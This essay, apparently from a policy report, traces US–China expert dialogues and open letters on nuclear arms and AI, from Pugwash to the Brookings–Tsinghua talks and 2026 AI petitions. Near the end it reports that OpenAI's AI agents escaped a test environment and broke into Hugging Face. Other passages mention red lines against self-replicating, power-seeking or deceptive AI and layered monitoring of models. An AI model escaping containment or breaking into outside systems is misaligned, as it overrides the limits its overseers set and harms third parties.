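American and Chinese experts have met privately for decades to discuss nuclear weapons, and since 2019 they have also discussed AI. They meet this way because a private dialogue needs only a few people whom the leadership listens to, while a mass campaign depends on voters, whom Chinese leaders don't have to win over. Santoro (2022), whose think tank, the Pacific Forum, organises some of the nuclear meetings, wrote that the two governments had never had an arms control relationship or even a dedicated official dialogue on strategic nuclear issues. Most discussion of those issues between the two countries took place among experts.

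### How a Track II dialogue works

A dialogue usually starts with two institutions, one in each country, that have good contacts in their own governments. Each picks its own team. Foundations often pay for the talks. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings, says that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI. Governments also pay. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on a series of nuclear meetings with China, according to CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The agency stopped funding the meetings in 2019, when fewer Chinese experts were taking part and the Americans had grown frustrated that the series had failed to bring Beijing into an official dialogue, which the agency had evidently hoped for.

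Organisers look for people who understand the subject and whom officials will listen to afterwards. The Chinese participants at a nuclear workshop in Beijing in January 2013 included Hu Side, a former president of the academy that designs China's warheads, and a senior colonel from the army's Academy of Military Science (Pacific Forum, 2013). Tsinghua's AI team has similar members. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (Tsinghua CISS, 2024) names 17 of them, including two retired senior colonels, and mentions a few "important" others who preferred to remain anonymous. One of the 17, Liu Chong, has also taken part in the nuclear dialogue. *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (Liu, 2024) describes that dialogue as an important channel for think tanks.

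Teams that want to publish need a text that neither government will disown. One solution is to have few signatories. In February 2026, only the two co-chairs signed a statement from a US–China dialogue on biosecurity run by NTI, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Brookings and Tsinghua wrote a glossary instead. By February 2023, Tsinghua had proposed 64 AI terms and Brookings 42, and the teams had worked out joint interpretations of 25. For the first six entries, which include "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", they compared definitions that their governments had already published, so they didn't have to negotiate a common one. These entries show where the two militaries mean different things by the same word, but do not resolve the differences. Members of the two teams have also written together, for instance in Sisson's *Steps toward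 AI governance in the military domain*.

Participants usually brief their governments, and this may matter more than anything they publish. Edelman, an MIT researcher and former official who belongs to the American AI team, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) why the talks appeal to governments. Officials don't have time to discuss one question for a hundred hours themselves, and they can deny any connection with ideas they dislike.

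Briefings can also discourage cooperation. After nuclear talks in Shanghai, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reported that summaries of the Chinese experts' opinions had gone to senior officials. The group thought it "highly likely" that these opinions contributed to the leadership's decision to suspend official talks. It cites no document to prove this, but the mechanism is plausible, since an expert who comes home convinced that the Americans have nothing to offer will presumably report that.

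### Pugwash and the National Academy talks

Chinese and Western nuclear scientists first met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival blocs since 1957. Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist with a doctorate from Caltech, went to several. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019), a history of American and Chinese scientists' contacts on arms control, reports that he met Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, there. China stayed away after the Moscow conference of 1960 and returned only in the mid-1980s.

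These early meetings had no visible effect on Chinese policy. In 1963 the premier, Zhou Enlai, asked Zhu Guangya, who ran the technical side of the bomb project, for a report on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Zhu's report, "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", recommended that China quickly learn to test underground. But personal ties survived, and Wiesner renewed his acquaintance with Zhou Peiyuan on a visit to China in 1974.

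By then China wanted American physicists' expertise. The Cultural Revolution had left Chinese science at least a decade behind, and Chinese institutes invited prominent foreigners to lecture on computers and particle physics. Richard Garwin, who had worked on the American hydrogen bomb, used his visit to bring up arms control. So did Wolfgang Panofsky, who later became the official adviser on Beijing's new particle collider.

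Panofsky also chaired a committee on arms control at the US National Academy of Sciences, which had held private talks with Soviet scientists since the early 1980s. When he proposed similar talks to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, it replied that, as a civilian institution, it was the wrong partner. The physicist T. D. Lee, a friend of both Panofsky and Zhu, helped him reach the right people. On 23 May 1988 Panofsky met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, with only an American undergraduate to take notes. The Chinese group included Hu Side, who was still attending such meetings 25 years later, and the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb.

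They questioned Panofsky closely about how his committee worked. He said its money came from private foundations and general funds. (CBRNE Central later reported that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency planned to pay the Academy for up to three dialogues a year on verification with Russian and Chinese scientists.) He also said the committee published no communiqués, so that people could speak frankly, but kept the US government fully informed. When a Chinese participant asked whether its advice influenced decisions, Panofsky said the committee couldn't be certain.

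He did give one example of influence. He said an earlier group of American scientists had helped persuade the Soviets that limiting offensive missiles made little sense without limiting defences, and that this had led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. He said the treaty suited China, whose small arsenal could still get through the limited defences.

The Chinese scientists had practical reasons to listen. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping formally ended atmospheric testing, overruling the people in charge of the weapons programme. The scientists learned from this that foreign politics could suddenly change their work, and they expected the United States to push for a ban on all tests. Talking to Americans helped them learn what to expect. Wang allows that some may have wanted arms control for its own sake.

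Wang also suggests that the dialogue may have helped persuade Beijing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and sign the comprehensive test ban in 1996. The most specific evidence concerns "peaceful nuclear explosions", the use of nuclear devices for civilian engineering. China had insisted on its right to carry them out. Panofsky's committee argued against them, citing failed American and Soviet attempts, and China dropped its demand when it joined the treaties. Yet He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had resisted these arguments, said he changed his mind because of the pollution and not because of Panofsky. Historians would need Chinese archives to learn whether either man's view affected the government.

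### Evidence from Moscow and Beijing

Two political scientists have tested claims like Wang's more systematically. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews to trace disputes over nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. Western scientists made similar arguments to Moscow throughout this period, so he could examine why Soviet leaders accepted them at some times and rejected them at others.

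His strongest material is on nuclear testing. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests, and he extended the moratorium several times while the Americans went on testing. Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who helped lead an international doctors' movement against nuclear war, had urged him to do so. In July 1986 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, helped an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, place seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet government had resisted foreign monitoring on its territory for decades, and private citizens were the first to get instruments in.

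Evangelista attributes this to how the Soviet system concentrated power. Outsiders had very few ways of reaching the leadership, but an idea that reached a receptive leader could become policy quickly. In a more open country, they would have found it easier to get a hearing, but so would their opponents, which would have made it harder to get their ideas adopted.

The main objection is that the Soviet Union was running out of money. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2001) that economic decline pushed Soviet leaders to retreat from the Cold War, and that the new ideas appealed to them largely for this reason. Economic decline explains the general direction of Gorbachev's policy better than the details, since the testing moratorium saved little money and letting in American seismologists saved none. But Evangelista's cases also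 depend heavily on one unusual leader, and the moratorium ended in February 1987 without persuading Reagan to stop testing.

In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard used Chinese writings and interviews to find out whether contact with foreigners had changed what Chinese specialists believed about security, or only their tactics. He found mostly a change of tactics. In *Social States* (2008), he examined why China signed the test-ban treaty. Concern for power alone could not easily explain the decision, because China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve the American lead. Johnston considered bribes, threats and a new military calculation as explanations and judged none of them sufficient. He concluded that Chinese leaders cared about being seen as a responsible major power and did not want to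 be among the few holding out against a popular treaty.

According to this account, foreign scientists contributed indirectly. China had hardly any arms control specialists in 1980. Meetings abroad, private dialogues and the official disarmament talks in Geneva helped to create a community of specialists who could tell the leadership what the treaty involved and how other countries would react if China refused it.

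Johnston's method of eliminating rival explanations works only if his list is complete and he has judged each one correctly. China went on testing until July 1996, two months before it signed the test ban, which gave its designers time to finish important work. Japan had frozen grant aid in 1995 in protest at the tests, so refusing the ban already had a small financial cost. The Chinese specialists he interviewed also had reason to describe their government as a responsible power. His conclusion is still persuasive, because the material incentives look small compared with giving up testing permanently. But he attributes China's decision mainly to the pressure of world opinion and gives private talks a supporting role.

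### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

Contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories went further than any Track II dialogue. They had official backing on both sides and took scientists into each other's workplaces. According to Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), in July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to arrange them.

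From 1995 to 1998, American specialists showed their Chinese colleagues how to account for bomb material and monitor an arms agreement. In return, they visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. Information they gathered there about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely, according to *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association.

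The US government cancelled the exchange programme after a political scandal in Washington, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). On 25 May 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, reported that China had stolen secrets about the W88 and six other American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The committee also alleged that Chinese scientists had used the exchanges to collect classified information.

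The Cox Report suggested that the scientists met without proper supervision. Di Capua, a scientist at Livermore, one of the American laboratories involved, replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999) that elaborate controls had been in place from the start and that the programme was only beginning to produce results. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues published a longer critique of the whole report. All three men had a stake in contact with China, but others doubted the report too. Some members of Cox's own committee questioned its findings, according to the Arms Control Association, and Beijing denied stealing anything.

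The exchanges ended even though they had been useful to American intelligence. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still asking Washington to restart them, beginning with the least sensitive work. Organisers of later dialogues learned that an accusation of espionage can end a programme whether or not it is true. This is one reason they avoid classified subjects and insist that nobody speaks for a government.

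### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held nine rounds by February 2024, in neutral countries or, during the pandemic, online. Its members include Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, and Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has spoken for the Chinese side.

In April 2024 Hass and Kahl listed what the teams had agreed on. Militaries should follow the law of war when they use AI-enabled weapons, including by distinguishing soldiers from civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm. People should oversee such weapons, and people, "not AI-enabled systems", must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams had also set up a working group to play through imagined military incidents involving AI and look for ways to contain them.

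The Chinese members Xiao and Zhu describe the pace more soberly. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, they write that the discussions "progressed haltingly" from 2019 to 2024 as strategic differences grew, and that civilian governance may be an easier subject than military security. Hass agrees that progress was uneven, with sudden advances after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. The dialogue has since widened, and in 2026 it produced a paper on the dangers of non-state actors obtaining AI, which MacCarthy and Schonander count as progress.

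### Did it prepare Geneva and Lima?

The main claim comes from Hass himself, who posted in April 2024 that the two teams had been meeting "to help lay the groundwork" for direct government talks. The blog Afternoon Tea For You (2024) preserved the thread. An article in China-US Focus similarly described such dialogues as an important foundation for official ones. MacCarthy and Schonander repeat the claim but don't describe themselves as participants. In its own interim report, Tsinghua welcomes the decision by Biden and Xi to start AI talks but takes no credit for it.

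The known membership gives the claim little support. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation at Geneva, is not among the 17 people on Tsinghua's list. His absence doesn't rule out a connection, because he could have read the experts' reports and the list leaves out the anonymous members. But the Geneva meeting came out of the Woodside agreement, so the experts deserve much credit for it only if they influenced that agreement.

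Hass's own assessment of the Geneva meeting weakens the claim. In July 2026 he called the meeting "shambolic" and said it was diplomatically unprepared, with each side expecting a different agenda. Five years of private talks had evidently not given the two governments a common idea of what to discuss. The talks may still have made officials more willing to meet, which is a smaller achievement and would not show up in an agenda.

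The claim looks stronger for the statement on human control that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, because Hass and Kahl had published almost the same principle seven months earlier and the teams had reached it before that.

But the US government did not need to learn the principle from a think tank, because the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar pledge. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (Harjani, 2024), an outside analysis written in Singapore a week after the Geneva talks, also suggested human control over nuclear weapons as an urgent subject for later meetings.

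Any influence is therefore more likely to have been on Beijing, which had made no such joint statement before. Chinese participants could have told their government that the Americans meant the pledge seriously and that China would give up nothing by joining it. Proving this would require a Chinese memo or testimony from an official who received such advice. So far, those crediting the talks have been participants and commentators who admire them. On present evidence, the talks probably made the pledge easier to agree on, but the two governments might well have agreed on it without them.

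### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Computer scientists have run a separate series of talks on extreme risks from AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a non-profit called the Safe AI Forum supports the meetings and takes no money from AI companies. Participants come from several countries and, unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, sign a public statement each time. The table draws on *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the lists of signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* and, for the London meeting, two Tsinghua University publications.

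| Meeting | Signatories | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | About 20, including the four conveners, Max Tegmark and Zeng Yi | Coordinated global action; a third of AI research spending to go on safety |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | About 25, including Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI | Ban AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
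| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Over 30, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland | International agreements for AI emergencies; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Over 30, including Hinton, Yao and Dan Hendrycks | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring; red lines that an international body can check; AI that is safe by design |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Include Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse; tests before release, and delays where necessary |

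(Sources disagree about the first date. The organisers give 31 October, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18–20 October. The later date may be when the statement came out.)

The scientists' demands became more concrete with each meeting. At Ditchley they mainly asked for cooperation and money, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* shows. In Beijing they named particular kinds of AI that nobody should build and warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks", according to Silicon UK. In Venice they turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global safety standards.

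The London statement is instead mostly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, though it mentions loss of control as a future risk. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) highlights its warning that groups with very little technical ability would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on a legal compact requiring models above set capability thresholds to pass tests before release. They also asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Tsinghua AIR (2026), the university's institute for AI industry research, printed the full text. The London agenda is easier for officials to take up because governments already worry about terrorists and hackers.

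IDAIS uses its meetings to reach officials directly. After drafting the red lines in Beijing, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organisers say that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The Shanghai group also met senior officials. On 24 July Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton and other guests of that month's World AI Conference, according to TMTPost. This is better access than most campaigners get anywhere, but a polite reception in Beijing is not evidence that a policy changed afterwards.

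### The April 2026 visit

Some private diplomacy is less formal. On 22 April 2026, three Americans arrived in Shanghai to talk about loss of control over AI, and they left Beijing six days later. They describe the trip in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who had worked at the White House, came from the Institute for Security and Technology. Mark Beall, formerly of the Pentagon's AI centre, runs the AI Policy Network. Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

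They spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how developers can use layers of monitoring, some of it by other AI systems, to supervise models too complex for people to check unaided. Kelly presented a method borrowed from intelligence work, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would point to a coming loss of control and then watch for them.

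The three had no Chinese counterpart team and produced no joint text, so their trip was closer to a lobbying visit than to a standing Track II dialogue. They also held private discussions with researchers, company representatives and officials, whom they don't name, and concluded there was a basis for a structured dialogue. They report that, while they were in China, a newspaper profile of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that AI would be on the agenda for the presidents' meeting in May. If so, they could at most have influenced the discussion of AI there.

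### Objections to private talks

Critics say that these meetings bring together people who already agree, and the lists of IDAIS signatories partly support this. About two-thirds of those who signed in Shanghai had signed at least one earlier statement, as had about half of those who signed in Venice. But Shanghai also had 11 new signatories, including two officials of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and a co-founder of the developer Stepfun. Officials and company founders could act on the demands, so their signatures matter more than another professor's.

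The charge applies less to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, because its retired colonels and former Pentagon officials don't start from a shared fear of AI. Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest. Neither government trusts the other, he says, but both have reason to worry about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens.

A more serious criticism is that Chinese participants deliver their government's message. Several are close to the state. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Supporters of scientific dialogue hope that a common technical language will keep politics out, and Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that it can "depoliticize" the subject. But Panofsky, who led the American experts in 1959 talks with the Soviets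 on detecting nuclear tests in space, found that whenever the two teams disagreed on a technical point, each took the view that suited its government. He called the attempt to separate science from politics "essentially a failure".

Participants reply that they need to meet well-connected people, since a Chinese critic of the government would have nobody to brief. Evangelista's Soviet cases support this argument, because Velikhov was useful to American scientists only while Gorbachev listened to him. Kelly and colleagues add that if Americans stay away, others will write the rules without them. They also describe their own purpose in China as making "the American case", so the Chinese side could likewise complain that the Americans are there to deliver a message.

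A fairer test is whether Chinese participants ever endorse something inconvenient to Beijing, and in London at least two did. Yao and Zhang, two of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed a call for tests and possible delays before the release of powerful models, though the statement binds nobody and so was easy to sign. It describes these measures as particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Almost all Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat American pressure on this point as an attempt to hold back China's industry.

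## Open letters and expert statements

An open letter takes weeks to organize and anyone can read it, whereas a private dialogue takes years to set up and involves few people. The letter's drafters hope that journalists will report who signed, that officials will feel they have to answer, and that people who had kept their worries to themselves will learn how many colleagues share them.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

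On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned BBC listeners about the hydrogen bomb in a talk called "Man's Peril". At first he wanted a neutral country to set up a scientific commission on the effects of nuclear war. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he soon settled on a simpler plan, a declaration by a few eminent scientists of different nationalities and politics. Albert Einstein signed the draft on his deathbed, and nine other scientists also signed, none of them from the Soviet Union or China. They included the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a communist, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller, a critic of Soviet science.

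*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), reproduced by Pugwash, urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle disputes peacefully. Its eleven signatories expected any ban on hydrogen bombs to collapse once a war began, but would have welcomed one as a first step. Although the text was general, it needed three footnotes to record individual reservations, which would be impractical with a thousand signatories. For example, Joliot-Curie wanted any limits on national sovereignty to have everyone's agreement, and Muller wanted disarmament to be balanced.

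Russell launched the manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. He feared a "damp squib", according to Pugwash's *Bertrand Russell, Joseph Rotblat* (1955), but the world's press took an intense interest, partly because Einstein had died since signing. Its critics included some scientists who had refused to sign.

The manifesto began by calling for scientists to meet, and Russell and his colleagues followed this up. A Soviet delegation came to a preliminary conference in London that August. The first Pugwash conference took two more years to organise, and its 22 participants included three Soviet scientists and one from China. The open letter's clearest result was therefore a private dialogue. McMaster University credits Pugwash with a "crucial role" in the test-ban treaty of 1963, although the declassified American documents emphasise world opinion and the American lead in weapons technology. Governments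 were slower to respond. In 2022, 66 years after the manifesto, the five nuclear powers borrowed Reagan's words to declare that nobody can win a nuclear war, which came close to the acknowledgement Russell had wanted.

### The text, the names and the addressee

Adding a demand to an open letter usually loses the people who disagree with it, so letters with many signatories tend to be vague. Russell needed only a few signatories and could negotiate with each of them, but organisers who want thousands have to leave out anything the signatories disagree about.

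Who signs a letter can matter more than how many people sign it. Readers expect a peace campaigner to favour talks with China, so they learn more from a retired admiral's signature. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Among the signatories, Fortune (2025) highlighted Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bush and Obama, and Prince Harry. A politician can't easily dismiss that list as the work of one party. The list also needed scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, because celebrities know no more about AI than other people do.

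The drafters also choose whom to address. A statement to the world is easier to ignore than a letter to a president, because no one in particular is responsible for answering it. But Chinese scientists would probably find it much riskier to make public demands of Xi Jinping than to sign an international text that names no leader. This may be why some of them have signed several of the global AI statements, which aren't addressed to any country.

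After publishing a letter, organisers brief journalists and ask for meetings with officials, where they present the list of signatories as proof of support. These meetings leave few public records, so outsiders often know almost nothing about who used the letter afterwards.

### Rival letters to Trump about China

In the summer of 2019, during the trade war, five American specialists wrote an open letter to President Trump and Congress about China. They included Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to Beijing, and Susan Thornton, who had run East Asia policy at the State Department. Martina and Landay (2019), in *Experts think Trump policy on China counterproductive*, reported on a leaked draft with about 80 names and a cover note asking for more. The letter, *China is not an enemy* (2019), appeared in the Washington Post on 3 July with 95 signatories besides its five authors. Michael Swaine,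 another of the five, told China Daily (2019) that they had wanted experienced people from many fields, "not just China experts". The signatories included a former acting director of the CIA, two former trade representatives and a former senator. The number of signatories later passed 200, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

The letter has seven propositions and opens by criticising Beijing for repression at home and aggression abroad. It then argues that treating China as an enemy weakens the Chinese officials who favour cooperation. It recommends defensive weapons in the western Pacific, more effort on managing crises with Beijing, and a larger Chinese role in international bodies. It doesn't mention AI or nuclear weapons. It ends by citing the number of signatories as proof that there is "no single Washington consensus" for hostility to China. The list of names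 was itself evidence for that claim, so to that extent the letter achieved something just by being published.

Beijing's praise for the US experts' open letter did not help it in Washington. On 1 July a Foreign Ministry spokesman found "some reasonable notions" in the draft, according to *Beijing approves of US experts' letter saying economic policies will backfire* (Wang, 2019), and three days later he commended the "rational and objective views" in the published version. *US Experts' Open Letter Fails to Eliminate Short-term Worries* (An, 2019) explained that Chinese media printed only excerpts because the full text was so critical of Beijing. An unnamed Trump official told The Washington Times (2019) that policy circles in Washington had not taken the letter seriously. The columnist, Bill Gertz, who clearly disliked the letter, wrote that it had "resonated in Beijing with the propaganda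 organs". Any open letter in favour of cooperation with a rival risks being discredited by the rival's praise.

James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, answered two weeks later with "Stay the Course on China". The letter's 130 signatories, who included former military officials and scholars, asked Trump to make his tougher policies permanent and "ultimately to defeat the PRC's global ambitions" (Washington Free Beacon, *Open Letter to President Trump Urges Him to Stay the Course*, 2019). The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called this letter "full of absurdity" (Wu, *'Full of absurdity'*). According to Giarra's *Xi Killed Convergence* (2019), the first letter's signatories feared that calling China an enemy would make it one, while Fanell's group thought it already was.

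Neither letter visibly changed American policy. Trump and Xi had agreed to restart trade talks on 29 June, before the first letter was published, and in August the US Treasury labelled China a currency manipulator. Fanell's group asked Trump to continue what he was doing, so his doing so does not show that the letter influenced him. The first letter had more effect on the argument among experts. It provoked the reply, and in September RAND's *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (2019) used it as a starting point for a more nuanced debate.

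### The 2021 letter on climate and a new cold war

In July 2021 more than 40 American progressive groups, including the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organisation, wrote to President Biden and Congress. They argued that hostility towards China was making it harder to deal with climate change, and asked for cooperation instead of a new cold war.

On 10 November the two governments issued a joint declaration on climate at the Glasgow conference. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the declaration, but climate envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua had already agreed a joint statement in April, three months before the letter. The Biden administration did not adopt the letter's wider demand to soften its China policy.

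That September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry that climate cooperation could not remain an "oasis" if the rest of the relationship was a desert. The progressive groups had made a similar argument in July for different reasons. Wang used the argument to seek concessions on other subjects, and American critics could now say that the groups were helping him.

### AI statements, 2023 to 2025

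On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, later known as the pause letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio were among the first thousand or so to sign, and over 30,000 people eventually did. Early versions of the list included forged signatures, including Xi Jinping's.

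The letter's demand was specific enough to check, and it was not met. No leading laboratory announced a pause because of the letter. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an early draft of the letter rather than to comply with it. He also criticised the letter's lack of technical detail. The letter had more success with politicians in Europe. A dozen members of the European Parliament agreed with its core message that April, though not with its more alarming passages, and called for an international summit on AI.

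Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, took the opposite approach and published a single 22-word sentence that proposed no remedies. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. Leaving them out allowed Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to sign it along with some of their critics. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed from China.

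This sentence has the best documented official response of any AI statement. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his government was looking at the issue "very carefully". In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence out in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. That shows it influenced her speech, but its influence on policy is less clear. Sunak announced an international AI safety summit on 7 June, a week after the statement appeared, and that November both China and the United States signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm. But Sunak had already met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May to discuss these dangers, and he also wanted to make Britain a centre for AI. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify without causing it.

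In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. It is one of the few texts to cover both AI and nuclear risk. Its signatories, 2,672 by the institute's count, asked world leaders to relaunch arms control talks and start building global governance for AI. The US and China held talks on AI in Geneva three months later, but their presidents had agreed to them before the letter appeared. China suspended nuclear talks with the US that July.

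The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with effective enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it. The call left the specific red lines for governments to negotiate. Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He was stating a general policy rather than responding to the call, but that policy ruled out much of what the signatories wanted.

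The call to prohibit superintelligence came a month later. The signatories want the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. They don't say who should impose the ban or judge whether it can end. The list grew from about a thousand names to over 50,000 within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety, and had reached 134,015 on the Future of Life Institute's page by 2026. A ban in only the US or China would leave the other country free to continue, so the call implies an agreement between the two, but the signatories don't ask either government for one.

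### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of nearly a dozen AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The employees warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this process.

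Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the petition had circulated inside the companies before its release. At launch it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Despite these prominent names, only a small share of staff signed. By one rough count using staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

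The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who gives those figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the wording helped attract so many senior people. The drafters asked for preparations, so people who thought it too early to slow down could still sign. They wrote "pacing" instead of "pause" and didn't spell out that some signatories fear extinction. He thinks any stronger text would have lost signatories. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that many signatories don't want a pause now, only the option of one.

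John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A view is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. An executive who would slow down if rivals did has little reason to say so until she learns that people at those companies feel the same way. She can learn this from a public list of signatories even if the government never replies.

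The petition doesn't mention China. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote separately that a mechanism could start with just the United States and China. The companies named in reports of the launch are all American except Mistral, which is French, so the petition isn't evidence of whether Chinese developers would accept such a mechanism.

The petition's influence will be difficult to trace. An unusual phrase like "deliberately pace" would normally make this easier, but Anthropic had published the same idea in June, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. He also said he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An official who later used the phrase could have heard it directly from either company.

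On 30 July Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter to President Trump in which it called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and described growing risks to national security and the American public. These are domestic reasons to act, which may appeal to him more than an international effort would.

The main statements compare as follows.

| Statement | Date | Signatories | Chinese signatories | Addressee | What it asks of the two governments | Official response |
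|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto | July 1955 | 11 | None | Governments, scientists and the public | Acknowledge that world war serves no purpose; settle disputes peacefully | Soviet delegation at a follow-up meeting |
| "China is not an enemy" | July 2019 | 100, later over 200 | Overwhelmingly American list | Trump and Congress | US: stop treating China as an enemy | Trump official dismissed it; Beijing praised it |
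| "Stay the Course on China" | July 2019 | 130 | None prominent | Trump | US: keep up the pressure | *People's Daily* attacked it |
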